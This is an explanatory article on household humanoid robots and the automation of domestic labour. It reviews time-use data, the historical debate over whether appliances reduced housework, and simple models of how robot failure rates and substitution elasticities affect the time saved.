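# Household humanoid robots and the automation of domestic labour

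## What is domestic labour, and what is a household robot?

A household humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human body that does, or is meant to do, chores in private homes, such as tidying, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning floors. Households have bought machines for chores for about a century, and nearly all of them do one job each. Several companies now want to sell a single machine that does many jobs.

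### What counts as domestic labour

Domestic labour is unpaid work that a household does for itself but could pay someone else to do. Economists mostly call it home production or household production. The usual test goes back to the economist Margaret Reid, who in 1934 identified the unpaid household activities that "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services", given enough income and a market that offers them. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, quotes Reid's definition and uses it to estimate how much time Americans spent on this work over a century.

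In practice, an activity counts as domestic labour if an outsider could do it and leave the household just as well served. Cooking qualifies because a hired cook can make dinner. Eating, sleeping and watching television do not, because nobody can do them on someone else's behalf. Statisticians apply the same rule to equipment. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, counts the family car as household equipment when it is used for errands but excludes the share of its use that goes on commuting, because nobody can commute for another person.

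The rule leaves some cases unclear. Some surveys count gardening and playing with children, and others don't. Ramey leaves both out, to match the older studies, but includes care for relatives who live elsewhere. Choices like these can change an estimate by a couple of hours a week. Doing two things at once is also hard to count. Under new international guidance that Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) summarise, a side activity counts as extra output only when a household would normally have to hire a separate service for it. A parent who minds a toddler while cooking may therefore be doing two jobs, since households usually hire a cook and a childminder separately.

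People do not necessarily want to be rid of a chore that passes the test. In a 1920s survey that Ramey cites, 55 per cent of American farm wives said they enjoyed cooking most, and laundry and cleaning ranked lowest. Respondents in 1985 also ranked both near the bottom.

Domestic labour divides into housework, which deals with things (meals, clothes, rooms), and care work, which deals with people (children, the ill, the old). The difference matters for robots because they can refold a badly folded shirt but can't safely use trial and error when lifting a frail person out of bed. However, *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work* (Addati, Cattaneo, Esquivel and colleagues, 2018), a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, uses "care work" for both, distinguishing "direct" care, such as feeding a baby, from "indirect" care, such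 as cooking and cleaning. Addati and colleagues also argue that the relational nature of care limits how far robots can replace people, which is plausible for feeding a baby but much less so for washing dishes.

### How much time it takes

The best figures for time spent on domestic labour come from time diaries, in which people record what they did during a day, activity by activity. Other surveys ask people to estimate their weekly hours, which they do badly. Ramey mentions surveys in which the answers added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, when a week has 168.

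The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025, each covering the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. A government shutdown stopped the interviews from 1 October to 12 November, so the autumn figures are based on fewer diaries than usual. People spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities, with women averaging 2.38 hours and men 1.58. The breakdown here uses the Bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, with hours converted to minutes. The averages include people who did none of the chore that day.

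| Minutes per day, United States, 2025 | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Cleaning indoors | 20 | 12 | 27 |
| Lawn and garden | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| Laundry | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Household management (bills, planning) | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Kitchen clean-up | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Pets | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| **All household activities, with smaller items** | **119** | **95** | **143** |
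| Shopping for goods | 18 | 16 | 21 |
| Looking after children at home | 22 | 14 | 29 |
| Looking after adults at home | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Helping people in other households | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Cooking is the largest single chore. The average woman spends a little under an hour a day on indoor cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up combined, and the average man spends about 20 minutes. Men spend more time than women on the garden, repairs and vehicles.

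These averages don't show how unevenly the work is spread across days and people. Only 16 per cent of people did any laundry on a given day, and those who did spent just over an hour on it. People aged 65 and over spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, while those aged 15 to 19 spent 43 minutes. The child care figures are low because most people have no young child at home. Among adults living with a child under six, women spent 2.8 hours a day on child care as their main activity and men spent 1.7. The table also leaves out the 5.1 hours a day that adults with a child under 13 at home spent with a child in their care while doing something else.

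India's division of the work is far more unequal. The statistics ministry's *Time Use Survey* (MoSPI, 2025) covered 454,192 people aged six and over in 2024. Women and girls spent 236 minutes a day on unpaid domestic services for their households, and men and boys spent 24. For unpaid caregiving, the figures were 47 and 13. The ministry's highlights give 289 and 88 minutes for domestic services, a much smaller ratio, because they average only over people who did some of that work on the day (81.5 per cent of females and 27.1 per cent of males). The minutes aren't exactly comparable with the American ones, because the Indian sample includes children and interviewers could record up to three activities in each half-hour slot. But survey method can't explain a ratio of roughly ten to one, against one and a half to one in the United States.

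Addati and colleagues estimated that people worldwide do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, equivalent to two billion people working eight-hour days. They used surveys from 64 countries, home to two-thirds of the world's working-age population. Women did 76.2 per cent of the work, averaging 4 hours 25 minutes a day each, against 1 hour 23 minutes for men. Household work made up 81.8 per cent of the total, or about 13.4 billion hours. Direct personal care made up 13.0 per cent and volunteering the rest. The estimate dates from 2018 and pools surveys from different years, so it indicates the scale of unpaid care work today but is not a current count.

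### Why GDP leaves it out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, excludes this unpaid housework. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, gives two reasons. Statisticians have no transactions to track because no money changes hands, and the time-use surveys that could replace transaction data are recent or missing. The United States has collected time-use data annually only since 2003, and many countries have never run a nationally representative survey.

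By convention, Bridgman notes, GDP includes goods that people make for their own use, such as farm produce eaten on the farm, but excludes services they do for themselves. It therefore counts the potatoes a farm family grows for itself but not the peeling and boiling. It also counts a servant's wages, so GDP falls when a family lets its housekeeper go and does the same cleaning itself. GDP counts a washing machine when a household buys it, but not the washing it does at home. The same would be true of a robot that a family bought outright, but if the family rented one, every monthly payment would count.

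Official statisticians do estimate the missing value, in side accounts next to GDP. Bridgman treats the household as if it were a firm that sells its services to itself at cost, with no profit. The value added is then

value = (wage × hours worked) + (cost of using equipment × stock of equipment),

where the equipment is mostly cars and appliances. By this method household production came to 16 per cent of extended GDP in 2024, meaning GDP with household production added in. It came to 30 per cent of extended consumer spending, a bigger share because households produce only things for consumption, whereas GDP also includes investment and government services. Bridgman remarks that household production is not capital intensive and that hours are its most important input. After a century of appliances, in other words, people's time still matters more to the total than their machines do.

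Any such estimate depends heavily on the wage used. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026) values 12.3 billion hours of unpaid work, including housework and shopping, in the September quarter of 2025. The hours were worth A$461.1 billion at the wage of the matching occupation for each task and A$306 billion at the minimum wage. The ILO study's world figure, 9 per cent of global GDP, uses minimum wages and so is probably a low estimate.

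### The machines

Household machines differ in how much of a chore they cover. A washing machine stays in one place and does only the washing, rinsing and spinning. Someone still has to gather and sort the clothes, load the drum, move the wet load to a line or a dryer, fold everything and put it away. A robot vacuum moves about by itself, using sensors to map the floor and cleaning it in strips as it steers round the furniture. An ordinary one has no arm, so someone has to pick up any socks left on the carpet.

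A mobile manipulator is a robot that can move around and handle objects, with one or more arms, on wheels or legs. A common indoor form is a wheeled base with an upright column that carries one or two arms ending in grippers. In principle, such a robot can open a washing machine and take the clothes out. A humanoid is a mobile manipulator with a roughly human body, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. A general-purpose home robot is one that its makers intend for many different chores, whereas an appliance does one. It does not need a head or legs, though people often confuse a robot's shape with its purpose.

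Software lets one robot body attempt many chores. Engineers can script every movement of a factory robot because the part always lies in the same place, but this does not work in a kitchen, where objects move around. Many newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model. This is a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) that takes in camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cups in the dishwasher", and outputs robot movements. As the robot moves, the network uses new camera images to produce the next movements. Much of the training data is recordings of robots at work. A home that supplied none of this data is called an unseen home, and a buyer's home will nearly always be one.

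In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator watches through the robot's cameras and steers its arms, often with a headset and hand controllers. Companies use teleoperation to do jobs the software can't manage, to collect training data, or both. It complicates Reid's test, because when a company's employee folds a family's laundry through a robot, the family has hired an outsider who works from another building.

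An intervention occurs when a person has to correct or take over from a robot that is working by itself. Two robots may both empty a dishwasher, one without help and the other with ten interventions, but the second requires somebody to stand by for the whole job.

### In kind or by degree

History gives some reason to expect that one machine that does many chores would change domestic labour only by degree, not in kind. Ramey estimates that Americans spent slightly more time per head on home production in 2005 than in 1900, despite the spread of appliances. One idea from economics that helps explain this, and would also apply to robots, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a household replaces its own time with machines when machines get cheaper relative to wages. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of machines raises the amount of machinery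 per hour of housework by about 2 per cent; at 0.5, it raises it by about 0.5 per cent. When the elasticity is low, cheaper machines do little to reduce the hours people spend on housework.

The other idea is rebound, the part of the time saved by a machine that goes back into housework because people wash more often or expect cleaner rooms. Suppose a machine cuts the work in each load of washing from two hours to one, and a family that used to do one load a week now does three every two weeks. The family saves half an hour a week instead of an hour, and the other half-hour is rebound.

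Household robots could differ in kind from earlier appliances, each of which took over one stage of a chore and left a person to carry things to the next. A robot that took laundry all the way from the basket to the drawer would replace that person, and would have more in common with Reid's paid outsider than with a washing machine. This would be true only if the robot did not need someone to intervene with every load.

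## Did earlier appliances reduce housework?

The United States has the longest record of time spent on housework, and most of the debate about appliances draws on it. Most American homes got electricity, running water and their first big appliances between 1900 and 1950. The work became much less tiring, yet full-time housewives in 1965 spent only about six fewer hours a week on it than housewives in 1900. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about why the hours fell so little, and some have denied that the decline was that small.

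### Why the hours might not have fallen

The Purnell Act of 1925 funded researchers who collected time diaries covering seven full days from more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms. In a 1973 dissertation and a 1974 article, Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national diary survey from 1965 and concluded that housewives of the mid-1960s spent slightly more time on home production than those of the 1920s. Ramey reexamined most of the original studies and found averages between 47 and 56.5 hours a week, apart from two small outliers, with no clear difference by decade or between farm and town. Vanek also found, as at least five of the original researchers had, that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them.

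The mix of tasks did change. Housewives in 1965 spent less time on cooking and clothes than the earlier women had, and more on looking after people. They also spent much more time on shopping, paying bills and travelling to the shops, because families now bought things like bread and shirts instead of making them.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that machines replaced household helpers while the housewife's own hours stayed about the same. By her account, one housewife with modern equipment could achieve in 1950 the middle-class standard of health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four in 1850. Robert and Helen Lynd, who studied an American town in the 1920s, quoted two well-off wives making a similar point: "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

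Ramey's estimates limit how much the disappearance of maids can explain. Servants' work fell from about eight hours a week per household in 1900 to one hour by 1950. A servant in 1900 worked around 60 hours a week, so there was roughly one for every seven or eight homes. Most housewives had no live-in maid to lose, although many families hired a laundress or sent their washing out.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who named the puzzle the "Cowan Paradox", gave more weight to rising standards. As electric appliances spread, the public was also learning about germs and nutrition. Housewives came to believe that a clean house and good meals would keep their families healthy, so they cleaned more and cooked more carefully. This resembles rebound, except that new medical knowledge would have led to some of the extra work even without the machines. Cowan and Mokyr agree that households accomplished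 much more in the same hours.

### Why appliances might have freed women anyway

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argues that appliances saved a great deal of time and that married women used it to take paid jobs. Its best direct evidence covers only laundry. In 1945–46 the American agency for rural electrification ran a test with 12 farm wives and reported in detail on one of them, Mrs Verett. Without electricity, she took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and another four and a half to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, plus running hot water, she washed it in 41 minutes and ironed it in an hour and three-quarters. She also walked about a tenth as far. The four-hour figure may be too low for women who used a scrubboard, because Mrs Verett already had a petrol-driven washing machine.

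A saving of six hours on one load is hard to dispute, but the time a family saves over a year also depends on how many loads it washes and what the housewife does with the time saved.

Greenwood and colleagues built a mathematical model of how appliances affected women's paid work, in which households decide when to buy new appliances as prices fall and whether the wife takes a job. When they entered the historical fall in appliance prices and rise in women's pay relative to men's, the simulated share of women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points. Cheaper appliances alone accounted for 28 of those points and the narrower pay gap alone for 10. The other 13 came from the two combined, since higher pay has little effect on whether a woman takes a job when housework fills her day. In a version with more flexible choices about appliances and working hours, appliances accounted for slightly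 more than half of the actual rise.

The estimate shows how much appliances could have done if they saved time, which the model assumes. In the model, women do all the housework, and a household that adopts the new technology needs fewer hours of it. The evidence that real households had saved time on that scale was a pair of figures that Greenwood and colleagues took from the economist Stanley Lebergott. They wrote that the average household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 hours in 1975.

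### The misread table

Ramey traced Lebergott's early estimates to their sources. One was a 1917 dissertation by John Leeds, who had surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. Leeds printed two tables on consecutive pages, the first showing that everyone who did housework, including servants and other relatives, spent a combined 102 hours a week on it, and the second showing that the housewife spent 56. Lebergott used the first table as if it described the housewife, so he estimated that she spent more than 40 hours a week on meals and washing up alone.

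The other source was the campaigner Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had described a twelve-hour day of housework that included six hours of cooking. Her figures were assumptions in a hypothetical example, not measurements.

Using these starting points, Lebergott estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey estimated a fall of six hours over almost the same period. Lebergott left out care of family members and Ramey included it, but that can't account for a sevenfold difference. Leeds's families were also unusual. All of them earned at least $1,000 a year and lived in houses, and homes with hired help had more work done in them. In a government diary study of the 1920s and 1930s, highly educated urban households, three-quarters of which had hired help, spent a total of 20 more hours a week on housework than rural households, most of which had no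 help.

According to Ramey, most economists who wrote about a large early fall in housework had relied on Lebergott, so there was far less evidence for it than one would expect from the number of papers repeating the claim.

### What the better estimates show

No diary survey before 1965 covered a representative sample of Americans, so Ramey had to adjust the older ones. Ramey used a 1920s study of about 500 housewives to estimate how weekly hours varied with family circumstances. A housewife with no children and at least some high school education spent about 44 hours a week on home production. A school-age child added almost two hours. If the youngest child was under one, the total rose by 17 hours, and if the youngest was between one and five, by almost seven. Women who had not attended high school spent about six hours more than those who had. Having electricity and plumbing made no detectable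 difference.

Ramey then applied these numbers to census data for each decade. Because families had fewer small children as the century went on and women had more schooling, the estimate for married housewives falls from 58 hours in 1900 to 52.5 in 1960.

Ramey's method applies the 1920s relationships to the whole period, which assumes that appliances made no difference to hours, the very point in dispute. Two checks support the assumption. The estimate for 1960 is very close to what the national diary survey found in 1965. Ramey also used the 1965 data to predict the weekly hours of the 1920s housewives, and got 51.8 against an actual 52.7. If washing machines and vacuum cleaners had cut the working week substantially, with nothing to offset the cut, these predictions would have been far off.

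The estimates for men and employed women are less certain because far fewer early studies covered them. For all groups combined, Ramey found the following changes in weekly hours of home production.

| Change in hours per week, United States | 1900–1965 | 1965–2005 | 1900–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | −6 | −12 | −18 |
| Men aged 18–64 | +7 | +6 | +13 |

Working-age women did 47 hours of housework a week in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. The average for the whole population rose from 16.4 hours in 1900 to 18.5 in 2005. Part of the rise occurred because children, who do little housework, fell from 40 to 25 per cent of the population. To test how much errors in the weaker estimates could matter, Ramey raised all of them for 1900. This added 2.6 hours to the average for working-age adults, far too little to create a dramatic decline.

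Half of the fall in women's housework hours came between 1965 and 1975, after most of the spread of electricity, plumbing and basic appliances. Among housewives with similar families and education, hours fell by about seven a week, including three from laundry and clothing care and two from cooking and washing up. Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had, and also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement. Nobody has separated these causes cleanly. Polyester may have mattered because it removed the need to iron some clothes, while better irons only made ironing faster.

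### Homes with appliances and homes without

Averages over a century can't show how a washing machine affects the family that buys one. In 2004, Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman studied this using the 1997 Australian time-use survey, which recorded both the equipment in each home and how its members spent their days. They found that appliances were rarely associated with less unpaid work for women, and sometimes with more. Their explanation was again rising standards. Komatsu (2026), in *The Effects of Time-Saving Technology Use on Household Time Allocation*, notes indirect support for this in the Australian data. Households with very different incomes spent nearly the same amount of time on housework, child care and shopping, which suggests that richer households may have used their machines to get better meals and cleaner clothes rather than to finish sooner.

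The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny replied the same year, in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), that Bittman and colleagues had mistaken differences between people for changes in people's behaviour. If a couple have twins and buy a tumble dryer, a survey will record that they do more laundry than their neighbours, even though the dryer has saved them hours. The survey can't show how much laundry they would be doing without it. Gershuny added that Bittman and colleagues knew of this problem but made the mistake anyway, and that the Australian survey was not unique, since many diary surveys since 1980 had recorded appliances.

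Australian homes with more appliances generally did not do less housework than homes with fewer. Gershuny's objection does not refute that finding, but it does undermine the inference that buying an appliance saves no time. The objection applies equally to studies with the opposite result. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, report that in Peru in 2010 the median woman in a home with a refrigerator and a washing machine spent 5.1 hours a day on chores and care, against 6.7 hours in homes without them. Peruvian homes with both machines presumably differed from the rest in many other ways, such as income and access to running water.

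Statistical controls only partly correct for such differences. *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) compared 12,979 married women, controlling for education, age, income, family make-up and neighbourhood. The women spent nearly five hours a day on housework. Those who owned a cooker spent 38 minutes less than those who did not, and those with a vacuum cleaner 10 minutes less. For an automatic washing machine the difference was three minutes, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it was 26 minutes among women who worked outside the home. Women with a microwave did 15 minutes more housework.

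A microwave is unlikely to create a quarter of an hour of housework a day. Homes with microwaves more likely differ from other homes in ways the controls miss, although Assaad and Ragab attribute results like this one to low ownership. The cooker result is also somewhat doubtful, because 94.5 per cent of the households had a cooker and the few without one are probably unusual in other ways. On their own, the nine appliances in the study together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in women's housework time.

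To measure the effect of appliances, researchers can give machines to some households at random or study a policy that did something similar. *Decreasing Domestic Drudgery* (Loureiro and Ajayi, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies from low- and middle-income countries, published since 2010. None dealt with washing machines, dishwashers or vacuum cleaners. There seem to be at least two candidates that the review missed. One is a 2021 study by Tewari and Wang, cited by Assaad and Ragab, of a Chinese rebate scheme that led rural families to buy more appliances. Housework fell, and more women took paid work.

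*Follow-up Report for “Washing Machines and Gender Roles. A Pilot Study Intervention”* (García-Jimeno and Peña, 2016) describes a small experiment that randomly allocated washing machines among poor families in and around Bogotá. The final sample had 78 households with a machine and 67 without. Mothers spent about 5.5 hours a week on laundry at the start and about 4 at the follow-up, but these averages combine the two groups, so the drop does not measure the machines' effect. At the start, the mothers also spent 17 hours a week on other chores and 47 on child care, so a machine that eliminated laundry entirely would have cut their unpaid work by about 8 per cent.

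### Did appliances send women out to work?

Appliances might have led women to take jobs even if total housework hardly changed, for example if husbands did more of it. Greenwood and colleagues' estimate prompted researchers to look for evidence from real households. That evidence is hard to interpret because a wife with a wage can more easily afford a washing machine, so ownership and employment will go together whichever causes the other.

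In *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer used American data from the 1960s to estimate how appliances affected married women's employment. Married women's decisions about work could also affect whether they bought appliances, so the researchers used ownership among single women in each state to predict which married women would own them. They reasoned that single women's purchases reflect local costs and not married women's decisions about work. They concluded that appliances explained about a third of the rise in married women's employment in that decade.

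Munro (2025), in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, applied the same approach to Brazil between 1991 and 2010 and found effects of similar size. Replacing washing machines with televisions in the calculation gave the same result. Televisions don't do housework, so the method was probably picking up something that rises along with all kinds of household goods, such as local prosperity. When Munro used a different predictor, based on the share of women working in household services, washing machines were associated with fewer women in paid work. Munro concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say that appliances raise married women's employment, but doesn't rule it out.

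Other estimates still suggest that appliances had some effect on women's employment. Comparing rich countries, Cavalcanti and Tavares found in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation* that more women were in work where appliances were relatively cheaper. For Peru, Medina and colleagues modelled a 75 per cent fall in the price of imported appliances relative to income. They attribute about a tenth of the rise in women's participation since 1993 to this fall, but their model produces 4 points of the actual 22-point rise, which is closer to a fifth. Either share is well below the half or more that Greenwood and colleagues found for the United States. Ramey's American evidence also fits poorly with the idea that appliances freed women for paid work, since total hours of paid work fell relative to hours of housework between 1900 and 1960.

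### Running water and electricity

A washing machine was little help until a house had water and power. The economist Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), treats the connection of homes to water, sewers, gas and electricity as a change that could happen only once. These connections spared households a great deal of carrying. Greenwood and colleagues note that less than a quarter of American houses had running water in 1890, and that the average household moved 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water around the home each year. The water alone came to about 90 kilograms a day.

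The early American diaries nonetheless show no saving in hours. Ramey found no link between utilities and housework in the 1920s data. In a 1943 study of small Mississippi towns, black and white housewives both spent around 53 hours a week on home production, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house. Families without water probably washed less. Ramey quotes a home economist of the period who thought dirt followed "as a matter of course" from being poor.

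Current research in poorer countries uses stronger methods and reaches different conclusions. The table shows the time saved on domestic work in Loureiro and Ajayi's review, using the lowest estimate where a study gave several.

| Change in the home | Studies | Minutes saved per week | Contrary results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner cooking fuel or better stove | 14 | 9 to 525 | One small increase in time, not statistically significant |
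| Electricity | 7 | 23 to 567 | One increase of 252 minutes |
| Water supply | 4 | 49 to 228 | None |

The ranges are wide, but most of the effects are statistically significant and a few exceed an hour a day. There are no comparable results for washing machines. One reason may be that a tap or a gas cylinder can completely eliminate walking to the well or gathering firewood, while people with washing machines still have to sort, hang and fold clothes. Most of this evidence is also rural, and over half of the studies come from India, where trips for wood and water can be long, so there was more time to save than for American housewives who pumped water in the yard in the 1920s.

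Services outside the house can matter too. In Assaad and Ragab's Egyptian data, married women did about 21 minutes less housework a day in neighbourhoods where every household had rubbish collection than in neighbourhoods where none did. This difference was twice as large as the one associated with having a vacuum cleaner.

### Robot vacuums

The robot vacuum is the closest thing to a household robot already in wide use, and a few researchers have measured how much housework it saves. Komatsu followed people in a Japanese household survey from 2019 to 2022 and compared the same person's housework in years with and without a robot vacuum. This partly answers Gershuny's objection, because it removes the effect of fixed traits such as a taste for cleanliness. Using a robot vacuum was associated with 1.9 to 2.8 fewer hours of housework a week, depending on the controls, when the average was about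 11 hours. Most of the reduction was among married women, and people did not sleep any longer.

This effect seems a little too large. Americans spend about 20 minutes a day, or just over two hours a week, on all indoor cleaning, and floors are only part of that. Japanese habits may differ, but a saving of up to a quarter of all housework, including cooking and shopping, probably reflects something besides the vacuum. A family might buy one in the same year that it moves to a smaller flat or gets a dishwasher. Komatsu acknowledges that the method can't rule out such changes. The survey also recorded only total housework, so it can't show whether people spent less time cleaning.

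In a randomised trial, Mizobuchi and Yamagami (2024) gave robot vacuums to a random selection of 300 households in western Japan. Komatsu reports that cleaning time fell, that people spent the saved time on other things at home, such as meals and rest, and that household electricity use rose by 1.83 per cent. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, describe the same trial as shifting time into cleaning and cooking, which would mean that some of the saved time went back into housework.

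Vrain and colleagues also ran a trial in ten British homes over 15 to 18 months, using repeated time diaries and device logs. The time people spent cleaning floors themselves fell by 45 per cent. Floors were cleaned 32 per cent more often, and total cleaning time, including the robot's running time, nearly tripled. A year later, most households cleaned less often than during the trial but still for longer in total than before it. Ten homes are too few to give a reliable average, and participants may have cleaned differently because they knew they were being studied. Still, the robots seem to have saved people time on this one chore, with much of the robots' running time going into cleaner floors.

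Robot vacuums also do only part of the cleaning. Komatsu cites a 2024 comparison by Morten Hertzum of robot and ordinary vacuum cleaners on nine kinds of surface. On seven of them, the robots either did worse or could not work at all, and they cannot clean stairs.

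## What would make a home robot a break with earlier appliances?

A general-purpose home robot could differ from a robot vacuum and earlier appliances in four ways. It might do a large share of all housework. It might also do the steps between machines, such as carrying, sorting, loading, folding and putting away. It might work unattended, and it might take on new chores through software, whereas until now a household has had to buy another machine.

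| | Housework it touches, out of the average American's 119 minutes a day | Does the steps between machines | Works unattended | Gets new chores by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Part of 10 | No | Between loading and unloading | No |
| Dishwasher | Part of 9 | No | Between loading and unloading | No |
| Robot vacuum | Part of 20 | No | Mostly | No |
| General-purpose robot, as its makers intend it | Up to 73 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

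Cooking, indoor cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up take the average American 73 minutes a day, or 61 per cent of all housework time. Without cooking, they take 39 minutes, or a third. A robot that did only the laundry, even perfectly, would remove at most 8 per cent of that time.

Appliances have done little to reduce the tasks between machines and have probably added some, since people have to load, empty or clear the floor for each new machine. Appliances also differ in how much attention they need while in use. A washing machine leaves its owner free for the hour it runs, while an iron has to be held the whole time.

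A home robot could learn new chores through software updates, whereas families had to buy earlier appliances separately, and these took decades to spread. Greenwood and colleagues chart this for American homes, where rich families bought each new device first and poorer ones waited for its price to drop. A family that already owned a capable robot could have it making beds on the day the company released that skill. Updates can't fix hardware limits, however, such as an arm too weak to lift a mattress. The family would also depend on the company staying in business and not charging extra for each new chore.

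### One load of laundry

Laundry is a useful example because machines took over its hardest part long ago and left the rest to people. It is also "the real test" for humanoids, according to the full title of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). The minutes below are illustrative and count only a person's time on a 10-pound (4.5 kg) load without ironing.

| Step | By hand | Washer and dryer | Robot that never fails |
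|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and sort | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fetch and heat water | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Wash, rinse and wring, or load the washer | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Hang out and take in, or move to the dryer | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carry and put away | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **22** | **0** |

Two measurements suggest that the totals are about right. Mrs Verett, the farm wife in the 1940s test, spent four hours on 38 pounds of laundry without electricity, or about an hour for 10 pounds. For modern equipment, Davis (2008), in *Durable goods and residential demand for energy and water*, valued the time that households in a small Kansas town spent on laundry at 41 cents a pound, using a wage of $12.08 an hour. That is two minutes a pound, or about 20 minutes for this 10-pound load.

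The washer and dryer saved 61 minutes per load of laundry, while even a perfect robot could save only the remaining 22. All 22 are spent on steps between machines, so a better washing machine would hardly reduce them.

No robot is perfect, so the saving has to allow for the time people spend minding it:

time saved = minutes taken over − minutes spent supervising − (failures × minutes to put each right)

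Suppose the robot takes over all 22 minutes and its owner spends two minutes giving instructions and checking the result. Suppose also that each failure takes up five minutes of someone's time, because they have to walk to the laundry room, free a sleeve from the dryer door and restart the robot. The robot then saves 20 minutes less five for every failure, so four failures in a load cancel the saving. If the load takes 50 separate actions, such as picking up a sock, opening a door or folding a shirt, four failures is a failure rate of 8 per cent.

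| Failure rate per action | Average failures per load | Minutes saved per load | Loads finished with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 19.75 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 18.75 | 78% |
| 2% | 1 | 15 | 36% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 8% |
| 8% | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 5 | −5 | 1% |

A robot that fails once in 50 actions still saves 15 minutes a load, but somebody at home has to step in on nearly two loads in three. To finish 95% of loads without help, it must fail no more than about once in 1,000 actions. A robot can therefore save time long before anyone could leave it running in an empty house, and only the ability to work unattended is new.

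The result also depends on how long failures take to fix. If each one takes ten minutes, two failures a load cancel the saving. Some failures, such as putting a wool jumper in a hot wash, can't be measured in minutes. Supervision can matter even more than failures. If a person has to watch while the robot spends 45 minutes handling the clothes, the family loses 23 minutes on every load, even when nothing goes wrong.

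Only trials in real homes can show which row of the table describes a particular robot, because factory conditions are easier. *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026) reports that a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels for 18 hours without human help, and that the company gives a success rate of 99.5 per cent in an industrial laundry. But towels are flat rectangles that arrive in large numbers, while a family's washing includes fitted sheets, bras and single socks.

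### When cheaper machines reduce hours

Saving time on one load doesn't settle what happens to a household's total hours, because the family can respond by doing more. Ramey uses a small economic model to show when machines reduce total hours and when they don't. A household gets satisfaction from things it buys, things it makes at home (clean clothes, meals, tidy rooms) and leisure. It makes home goods out of machines and its own hours:

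home goods = [θ × K^ρ + (1 − θ) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the amount of machinery, N is hours of housework, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on machines. The number ρ, which is always below 1, sets how easily one can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution is ε = 1/(1 − ρ). If w is the hourly wage and q the cost of renting a unit of machinery, the household does best when

K/N = [θ/(1 − θ) × w/q]^ε

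Whatever the elasticity, cheaper machines or higher wages always raise the machine-to-labour ratio, the amount of equipment a family has per hour of housework. Whether the family also does fewer hours depends on how much more equipment it gets.

In Ramey's model, the household devotes a fixed share of its resources to home goods, which it produces with its own time and with machines it rents out of its wages. If the price of machines halves and the household uses three times as many, it spends more on machines, which leaves less of the fixed share for its own time. If it uses only 1.5 times as many, it spends less on machines and its hours of housework rise. Cheaper machines therefore reduce housework when the elasticity is above 1 and increase it when the elasticity is below 1.

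In one example, machines and time have equal weights (θ = ½), and the price of a unit of machinery falls from one hour's wage to a quarter of an hour's wage.

| Elasticity | Machinery per hour of housework | Hours of housework | Home goods produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times as much | Down 60% | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | 4 times as much | No change | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | Up by a third | 1.8 times as much |

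A household's own time initially accounts for half of its spending on home goods. If the price of machinery falls to a quarter of its old level and the elasticity of substitution between machinery and time is 2, the household uses 16 times as much machinery per hour of its own time. It then spends four times as much on machinery as on time, so time's share of spending falls to a fifth. If the elasticity is 0.5, the household spends half as much on machinery as on time, and time's share rises to two-thirds. In both cases, the household gets much more done at home.

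Ramey concludes that, in theory, there is no Cowan Paradox, since housework can rise, fall or stay the same when appliances improve. From a century of American data on wages, appliance prices and housework, Ramey estimates an elasticity of 0.8, which in the example would raise hours of housework by about 14 per cent. Ramey calls the estimate "merely suggestive", because both series trend over the century and trending series can look related by chance. The ratio of paid work to housework also hardly changed with the price of appliances over the century, which fits an elasticity close to 1.

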